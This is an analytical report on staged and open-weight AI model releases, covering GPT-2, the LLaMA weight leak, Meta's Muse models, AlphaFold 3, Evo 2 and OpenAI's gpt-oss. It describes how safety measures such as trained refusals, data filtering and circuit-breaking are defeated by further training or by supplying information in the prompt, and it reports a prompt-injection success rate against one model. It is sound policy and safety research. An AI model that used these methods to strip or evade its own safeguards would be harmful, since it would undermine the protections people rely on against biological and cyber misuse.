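By November, OpenAI had seen people put the smaller versions to good use, such as completing code and correcting grammar, and had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also doubted that withholding the model still achieved much. More than five groups had told the company by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Other developers had since published larger language models. Withholding the model could delay a determined group, but OpenAI had already described how the model worked.

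The company also said it wanted to show other developers a complete staged release, from the smallest version to the largest, as a test case for more powerful models. This reason was unrelated to GPT-2's risks.

The Middlebury result weighed against release, since it confirmed one of OpenAI's original fears, but the company published anyway. In August it had said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans. But it set no threshold in advance, so outsiders couldn't tell how bad a finding would have to be. Even if OpenAI had stopped, it could have withheld only the next version, because three were already public.

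### The argument over withholding it

Some researchers called the February decision a sensible precaution, and others called it a publicity stunt. The sceptics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of a model that often drifted off topic, and the lack of visible misuse later seemed to support them. On the day of the final release, The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) treated the affair with some amusement. But nine months without known misuse of the smaller models cannot show whether caution was reasonable in February, when OpenAI did not know how people would use them.

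Critics also objected that OpenAI had made its results hard to check, when science depends on such checks. The company had published impressive scores but withheld the weights, data and training code, so outsiders had to rebuild the model at their own expense or take its word for the results. This burden fell mainly on academics with small budgets, and the partnerships reduced it only for the four groups OpenAI had chosen.

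The third complaint was that others would soon build the same thing. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, said he would publish his own version, then changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to prove that they could, and their success showed that withholding GPT-2 delayed similar models by months at best.

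*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published by fast.ai, a teaching organisation, set out the case for release because that side had received little careful attention. It left open whether OpenAI should have published. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. It conceded that people had long been able to fake pictures with Photoshop, but argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that the public had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

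OpenAI had anticipated some of these objections. Its first announcement called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model. OpenAI argued that the delay would initially limit how many did so and give the field time to discuss when to publish. The company was testing a publication norm as much as protecting the public from GPT-2, and practising on a weak model carried little risk.

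The norm spread a little. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of GROVER, a model that writes and detects fake news. Hugging Face withheld a large model in May, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator in August. These were voluntary choices in a small field where many people knew each other.

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in 2025, and it offered GPT-3 only through an API in 2020. The Chinese developer Z.ai used a form of staged release in 2026, when it restricted access to GLM-5.3 for a period before publishing the weights.

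One weakness of the GPT-2 process was that OpenAI chose its own examiners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Auditors could then write an unflattering report without worrying about being excluded from the next round.

A staged release also fails if the weights leak early. In 2022, Stability AI let people use Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before it published the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. The company lost most of the time it could have spent looking for misuse.

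### LLaMA: weights for approved researchers

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was more than ten times as large. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and company laboratories could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Approved researchers downloaded the files to their own machines.

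On 3 March, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies and continued to accept applications, but it could do little else.

By mid-March, Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, and researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 training the smallest version to follow instructions. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the model's risks before distributing it.

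The failure is easier to understand with some arithmetic. Suppose that each of *n* recipients has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, and that they act independently. The probability that at least one of them leaks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.4% with four recipients and 63% with a thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true probability, but the growth in risk explains why OpenAI could share GPT-2 with a few partners for months while Meta's much wider programme failed almost at once. Careful vetting lowers the chance that each recipient leaks, but a programme that aims to serve a whole research community keeps adding recipients, any one of whom could make the weights public.

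A developer that gives weights to many selected people should review the model as if it were going to publish the weights, because an application form gives the developer no more control over the copies than open release does. The form may delay wider access, and it gives the developer legal grounds to complain about a leak.

API access would have prevented the LLaMA leak, because customers never receive the weights and so cannot post them. Structured access in which researchers use the model on the developer's servers would also have prevented it, though this would hinder researchers who need to examine the weights directly. API access has its own weaknesses, such as distillation and theft from the developer's servers, but these played no part in the LLaMA leak. The leak is therefore not evidence against API access, and it does not show that every form of restricted access fails within a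 week.

### From Llama 2 to Zuckerberg's reservations

Meta responded by making its next model more widely available. On 18 July 2023 it published Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and anyone who accepted the licence could download it. The licence forbade harmful uses but allowed commercial use, although companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Meta delayed a version with 34 billion parameters because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently.

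Meta continued to restrict some models by licence. In June 2024, Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* announced five research releases, including parts of Chameleon, a model that handles both text and images, which were licensed for research use only. After LLaMA, the company can hardly have expected such terms to stop a determined misuser, but they do restrain businesses, which have lawyers and risk losses if they breach a licence.

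Zuckerberg gave his fullest defence of openness in July 2024, in the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied Llama 3.1 405B. Much of his case was commercial. He argued that Meta lost little by giving its models away because selling access to them was not its business, and that it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system as it had depended on Apple's phones. He also said developers would gain control, privacy and lower costs.

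He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and because governments and large companies with more computing power could use them to keep smaller misusers in check. He thought rival states would probably steal closed models anyway, since the weights fit on a small storage device. He wanted to judge harm by comparing a model's help with what people could quickly find through a search engine.

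The argument about theft applies better to states than to criminals, who mostly cannot break into a large company. The argument about computing power works for harms that defenders can counter with more of the same technology, such as floods of spam. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a small group might cause a disaster that more computing power could not undo.

Zuckerberg was more guarded a year later in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence would bring new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Speaking to investors the same day, he wondered whether publishing very large models mainly helped competitors, because few other people could run them. Like Anthropic, Meta had both safety and commercial reasons to limit release.

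### Muse Spark closes, Muse Glimmer opens

On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. *Life After Llama* reports that the decision worried developers who had built projects on Llama. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) says Meta turned to closed models because it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits poorly with the theory that companies publish weights because they are behind. A company that is behind may also decide to keep its weights closed because it needs the revenue.

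Meta introduced a new version of its safety policy with Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes this version as more rigorous than the original. Meta tested the model before and after adding safeguards. Some were built into the model, such as filtered training data and trained refusals, and others ran alongside it on Meta's servers. In a safety report dated 28 April, Meta (2026) concluded that together the safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level "for release in Meta AI", its own assistant. This conclusion applied to a product whose use Meta could monitor and did not cover the release of downloadable weights.

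The difference mattered more with the next version. In its evaluation report of 9 July, Meta (2026) said that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a system. Meta then added several layers of protection, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released the model through an API.

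A month later, on 10 August, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters, runs on a single consumer graphics card, and is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta trained it on the outputs of Muse Spark and intends it for agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps.

Meta describes its review in the model card *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. Glimmer does not count as "Frontier AI" under the company's policy because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's preparedness team assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three fields: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control.

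The team ran tests for only one of these ratings, the one for chemistry and biology. They used six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and a set of tests on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers. The table gives four of the benchmark results as percentages.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
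| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Kimi K3 did better than Glimmer on all six benchmarks, and Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. This is a marginal-risk argument, and the comparison with Gemma and Qwen supports it better than the comparison with Kimi K3, which is far too large to help a misuser who has only a home computer. Gemma and Qwen are about Glimmer's size and were already public. Glimmer scored above both in hazardous biology and laboratory protocols, but not by enough to suggest a new kind of danger.

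Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, which had received "moderate or lower" in both fields, because Glimmer is broadly weaker. Verdict repeats Meta's claim that it had assessed the model for open release "across all relevant categories", which overstates what Meta did for these two. The inference holds if Muse Spark received its ratings without its safeguards. If it was rated with filters running on Meta's servers, the ratings don't show how safe a model is when anyone can run it without filters. Meta does not specify in the card which ratings it used.

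The card also doesn't describe a worst-case test. For everyday safety, Meta tested the model with filters on its input and output, and it recommends that developers add their own protections. Those tests don't show how the model would respond to someone who misuses it without the filters. Honest users also face some risk. An agent may encounter malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page, and in a test of such attacks, 28.4% succeeded against Glimmer, which was slightly worse than Gemma's result and better than Qwen's.

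### Muse Spark Open

When Zuckerberg announced Glimmer, he also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model, but in Meta's own comparison it scored 76.4 on a coding test, while Kimi K3 scored 85.

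Meta could not rely on the successor to Muse Spark 1.1 being weak, since Muse Spark 1.1 had reached "high risk" before safeguards in July. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the successor extra safety training for release with open weights and said that it had passed the release criteria in the company's safety framework. Such training helps against casual misuse, but not against someone able to train the model further. The crucial evidence would therefore be how the model performed after a capable misuser had removed that training, but Mint reports no such result.

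Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta still offers its stronger Muse Wonder models only through its own services.

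## Biology models: AlphaFold 3, Evo 2 and leaving data out of training

Meta can keep its Muse Wonder models closed without explaining why. A developer of biology models that wants to publish in a leading journal usually has to justify withholding a model, because scientists expect to see the code and data behind a result.

Google DeepMind faced that expectation in 2024, when it described AlphaFold 3 in Nature but did not publish the code. A year later, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, published everything about its Evo 2 model. It tried to make the release safe by leaving certain viruses out of the training data, which meant making an important safety decision at the start of the project instead of the end.

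### AlphaFold 3 and the journal

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins, DNA, RNA and smaller molecules, and how they fit together. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off that uses it to look for new drugs. Nature published the paper, Abramson (2024), on 8 May 2024 without the code or the weights. Scientists could use the model only through a web server, and only for non-commercial work.

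AlphaFold 2 had come with its code in 2021, so many biologists expected the same of AlphaFold 3. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* describes them emailing one another within an hour of the paper's publication. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said of the paper's claims: "We can't test them. We can't reproduce them."

A group of researchers sent Nature a letter of protest on 14 May, and more than 1,000 scientists eventually signed it. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for the journal. He repeatedly asked for the code and never received it, according to the letter, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Peer reviewers check whether a result is sound, not whether a model is dangerous, but they need access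 to the model before publication, as safety auditors do. Nature published the paper even though one of its reviewers did not have that access.

Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to defend the decision on grounds of biosecurity and ethics, according to an opinion article in the science magazine Undark. The article called the concern understandable but pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason. It argued that journals should hold companies to the same standard as everyone else, and that DeepMind could have posted the work as a preprint, a paper without peer review, until it was ready to share the materials.

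DeepMind's stated reason was partly commercial. The company said the web server balanced researchers' access against its commercial interests, according to a Nature news report that Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reproduces. It soon gave in to the protest and promised a more open version within six months.

DeepMind kept that promise on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academic scientists could get the weights, on request. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told a university mailing list that applicants filled in a form and waited two or three days for approval. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes the terms, which also restrict the model's output to non-commercial use on behalf of bodies such as universities, charities and governments.

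These terms suit a company protecting a drug business better than one worried about weapons, because they exclude law-abiding pharmaceutical firms but admit university scientists regardless of their intentions. A protest about reproducibility would also be an odd reason to drop a biosecurity restriction, since it does not make the model less dangerous. DeepMind may still have had safety concerns that it did not publish. If so, sending weights to every approved academic was a weak way to address them, since LLaMA's weights had leaked the year before after Meta shared them with approved researchers.

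### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2 works on DNA much as GPT-2 works on English. It learned to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence by training on about nine trillion letters of DNA from organisms across all domains of life. The Arc Institute built it with Nvidia and several universities, in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues announced the model in February 2025 in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They also published its weights, code and training data, which makes it open source in the strict sense. Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in March 2026.

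Other scientists soon began using the release. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, describes work on harmful mutations in farm animals and an adaptation for studying how DNA folds inside a cell.

A model trained on genomes might also help somebody design a dangerous virus, so Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi. The developers kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* mentions only viruses that infect humans, but the exclusion was wider.

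*From prompts to genomes*, an article from October 2026, reports that genome models have already been used to design working viruses that infect bacteria and differ substantially from natural ones. It also stresses that a plausible sequence can still fall far short of a working virus, which must copy itself, package its genome and function inside a host.

### How well the exclusion worked

Evo 2's developers first checked the model just before releasing it. BioNews reports that when they prompted it for the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA. The model also did badly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

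One measure in such tests is perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about each next letter. If a model gives the correct letters in a sequence of length *N* the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*.

DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses blindly gives each a probability of one quarter and has a perplexity of 4. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. High perplexity on human viruses means that the model has learned little about them, but it does not show how easily someone could teach the model about them.

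The exclusion clearly weakened the model as released. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for ESM3, a protein model that did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. This is decent evidence that a biology model's capabilities depend on the data it learned from.

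The effect of leaving data out of Evo 2's training did not last well once other people could modify the model. Bloomfield and colleagues report a study in which further training made the model's predictions about human viruses better than those of the version the Arc Institute released. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, which summarises a second study, also concludes that the exclusion held up poorly. Both studies concern a model's predictions on a computer, which are a long way from a working virus in a laboratory.

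Jaspreet Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, co-authored both the Evo 2 preprint and the first of these studies. The study was therefore not wholly independent, but her involvement is little reason to doubt its result, which was unflattering to Evo 2. Both studies came too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

### Deep Ignorance

Filtering held up much better in an experiment with ordinary language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, removing text about dangerous biology from the training data of some. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Several large developers had already mentioned filtering their own data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

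The team filtered the data in two stages. A program first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two and needed no further review. A small language model then classified the rest by whether they were about dangerous biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training required, so computing power is a weak reason for a developer not to filter.

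O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the keywords caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set, including a good deal of harmless science. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

The team tested what the models had learned with questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge that Meta later used on Muse Glimmer. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and are not dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the four options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test.

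The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one in general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text could still have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers then tried to break the safeguard and compared it with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics.

| What the testers did | Filtered training data | Circuit-breaking |
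|---|---|---|
| Trained the model further on text about biological threats | Held for 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Trained it further on ordinary encyclopedia text | Held | Soon failed |
| Put a passage with the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Combined further training with such a passage | Failed | Failed |

A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and 10,000 steps covered about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps at most. The result with encyclopedia text suggests that honest users will not weaken this safeguard by accident, although they can weaken trained refusals that way.

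Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt because it removes knowledge but not the ability to read. A model that has never learned about a virus can still understand a scientific paper on it. This is a serious limitation for agents that search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the paper could read it without the model, so the model may not add much. That is true of someone with scientific training, but a beginner might need the model's explanation more than the paper.

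Using both methods together gave better protection against several attacks but still failed the last test in the table. The team also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, but this did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

How much protection 10,000 steps offer is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone able to train a model for 100 steps can probably afford thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to create. Their models were small, weaker than other open models of the same size, and not trained to hold a conversation. The experiment is strong evidence that filtering beats the alternatives for such models, but it doesn't show that the margin would be the same for a frontier model.

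### Why the two results differ

*Deep Ignorance* and the Evo 2 studies used different tests, so their results are not directly comparable. The kind of knowledge involved may explain some of the difference in results. *Deep Ignorance* tested facts that appear in a small share of documents and that a model cannot easily infer from the rest. Evo 2 learned general patterns in DNA, and some may apply to organisms left out of its training data.

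Filtering by one developer protects an open-weight model only as long as the missing data is hard to find or expensive to produce. Many viral genomes are already public, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) warns that other people can train a published model on whatever its developer left out.

### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate, possibly because a model needs to be trained on abusive text to recognise and avoid it.

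Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology fits the first description. A developer can remove specialised virology and still have a model that writes, programs and explains school biology. High-quality biological datasets are also scarce outside areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies. Producing new ones takes laboratories, money and expertise.

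Hacking depends more on general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand code and spot mistakes in it, and it needs the same skill to repair the flaw. A developer could remove texts on known attacks from the training data, but could not remove the underlying ability without spoiling the model as a programming assistant. The model can also develop that ability without training on texts about hacking, by practising on ordinary software and learning from whether its code works.

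Attackers also supply much of the relevant information themselves, and filtering failed in that situation. An agent looking for a flaw reads the target's code as it works. When GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox, it started from security fixes that were already public. Filtering can do little about this, so a developer of an open-weight model has to rely more on testing what the model can do and deciding whether to publish it.

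Another advantage in biology is that a person with a harmful design still has to make it. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders, and laboratories can control materials. These checks still work after a model is released, but only where companies apply them.

Even in biology, it is unclear which data developers should remove. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that experimental data on how viruses behave are especially important, but acknowledge that some models predict a virus's fitness from genetic sequences alone. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) adds that large collections of harmless genomes might also contribute to dangerous abilities. If they do, a developer would have to remove so much data that the model would lose much of its scientific value.

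### How many biological tools are open

Evo 2's developers did more than most to limit misuse. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to measure the risk of misuse across AI tools for biology in a Global Risk Index. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index considers what a tool could contribute to misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it. The index does not name the tools in its final assessment, which avoids pointing people to tools they could misuse but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

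The most widely quoted survey figures appear in the International AI Safety Report 2026. According to a summary by the British institute BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open. Together, these figures imply that about 14% of the highest-performing tools both have this potential and are fully open. The percentages may rest on few cases, since 61.5% could represent as few as eight of 13 tools.

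BISI also reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. Many biology tools do nothing dangerous and need no safeguards, so this figure may overstate the problem. The share of high-risk tools with safeguards would be more useful. Still, the numbers suggest that open release is common even among the tools that most need careful review. The researchers who proposed the data controls described by Axios also complain that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

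RAND is following the index with a second project, described in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

### Controlling the data instead

If anyone can add the missing data to a published model, one answer is to control access to the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, sets out this idea, which more than 100 researchers have endorsed. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are dangerous and have to guess what to exclude.

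The detailed version by Bloomfield and colleagues sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name resembles that of laboratory safety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most of biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of who uses the data |
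| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity and credentials |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from taking out the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, so the model could not become open-weight even if it did well in a safety review.

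For other models, the proposal could make open release easier to justify. A developer that leaves out dangerous data could publish its model's weights with less fear that someone will find the data and train the model on them. The people who control the data would take over some of the work that a closed developer does with filters and account checks.

The plan covers only newly created data, which leaves a large gap. Viral genomes already online would stay there, so the plan would not fix the weakness in Evo 2's data exclusion. It should work better for future experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, provided other countries adopt similar rules. Otherwise a laboratory abroad could publish the same kind of data.

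Scientists also have reason to worry about delay, because committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to decide, and researchers have few ways to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules, with fixed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as publicly funded laboratories. Officials would lift the restrictions on data about a virus causing a significant outbreak, when quick sharing can save lives.

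Other proposals differ in what they cover. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo on managed access, Judd (2026) considers a much wider range of data, including data on crops and livestock, and complains that American databases are too fragmented for researchers to combine. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, favours levels of access matched to risk but considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough. Her organisation has also proposed managed access to the AI tools themselves, with structured access replacing open release for the riskiest tools.

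Trump and colleagues focus on the time between a developer noticing a dangerous ability and releasing the model. They want outside experts to use that time to test the model and strengthen defences such as DNA screening. The period would end when this work was complete, not after a fixed number of days. They acknowledge that a company could abuse the delay to protect its business, so they ask for published criteria and independent audits.

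They also want evaluators to consider what a model could do if someone gave it more biological data. OpenAI ran a similar worst-case test for biological risk on gpt-oss. Testing Evo 2 this way could have exposed the weakness of its data exclusion while the developers could still withhold the weights.

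## gpt-oss: OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing weights

OpenAI ran its worst-case test before it published the weights of gpt-oss, so a bad result could still have stopped the release. The company modified copies of the model to make them more dangerous, compared them with other models and asked outside experts to criticise its methods. It described the work in a research paper and a model card.

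### The July delay

OpenAI first planned to release the model in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. On 11 July, a few days before the new launch date, he announced a second delay to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", Gizmodo reported. Aidan Clark, whom The Decoder's *OpenAI will debut an open-weight LLM soon* (2025) calls the company's head of research, likewise said that OpenAI could not deprecate, or retire, this model.

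OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August, about three weeks late. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) presented the release as a way for OpenAI to get off the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology secret. OpenAI therefore stood to improve its reputation by releasing a model that it was also responsible for checking.

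### What OpenAI wanted to find out

Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that these refusal rates describe only the released version. So the team, all at OpenAI, trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They kept these copies private and published only a general description of the training.

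OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit makes sense because anyone who could would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the unmodified model was below High in all three fields the framework tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI did not train a special copy for self-improvement because gpt-oss was far below High in that field and extra training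 was unlikely to bring it to that level.

For the modified copies, OpenAI asked two questions:

- Could an attacker train gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology or cybersecurity?
- Would the release significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models?

To answer the first question, the team compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too. The stakes were greatest in biology, where OpenAI had begun to treat its ChatGPT agent as High in July. To answer the second question, about marginal risk, the team compared gpt-oss with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

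### Results in biology

The table shows how the modified gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The comparisons with other models come from Wallace and colleagues, and some of the expert scores come from the model card.

| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
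| Tacit knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a higher baseline | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

Tacit knowledge is what laboratory workers learn from practice or colleagues and seldom write down. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure, and TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that experts wrote for the test and that are not online. The modified model was thus good at answering biology questions but worse at working out why an experiment had failed. It also cannot read images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

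SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

Accounts of the tacit knowledge results differ slightly. Wallace and colleagues put the modified gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, but OpenAI's model card puts o3 first, and Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model. The difference may be because Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the model card uses the final one. A one-point gap is too small to matter anyway, since the margin of error on some of these tests is several points.

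Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. This is worrying because removing refusals is cheap, so an attacker might get much of the improvement without the large budget OpenAI assumed.

OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss safer by filtering hazardous biology out of its training data and roughly halving the share of several other biology datasets. The halving seems to have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found that the two models did about equally well in biology. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering worked well, because those researchers removed nearly everything on the dangerous subjects, while the halving only made general biology less common.

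### Results in cybersecurity

OpenAI ran two kinds of cybersecurity test. The first used "capture the flag" puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a player breaks into a specially prepared program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level puzzles, the modified gpt-oss scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the unmodified model was within the margin of error.

The second kind of test required models to carry out an attack from beginning to end on five simulated computer networks. Every model scored zero without help. The paper reports some success with hints, but the model card says that no model solved a network even then. Wallace and colleagues expect a human professional could solve all five.

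The extra training helped so little partly because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model also failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early.

An attacker could still let the model try again and again. To estimate how much this would help, the team fitted its results to the formula

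chance of success within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a single try and *α* measures how much the tries resemble one another. If *α* is 1, every try is independent. If it is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes and each further try adds less. By this estimate gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could afford that many, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed long before.

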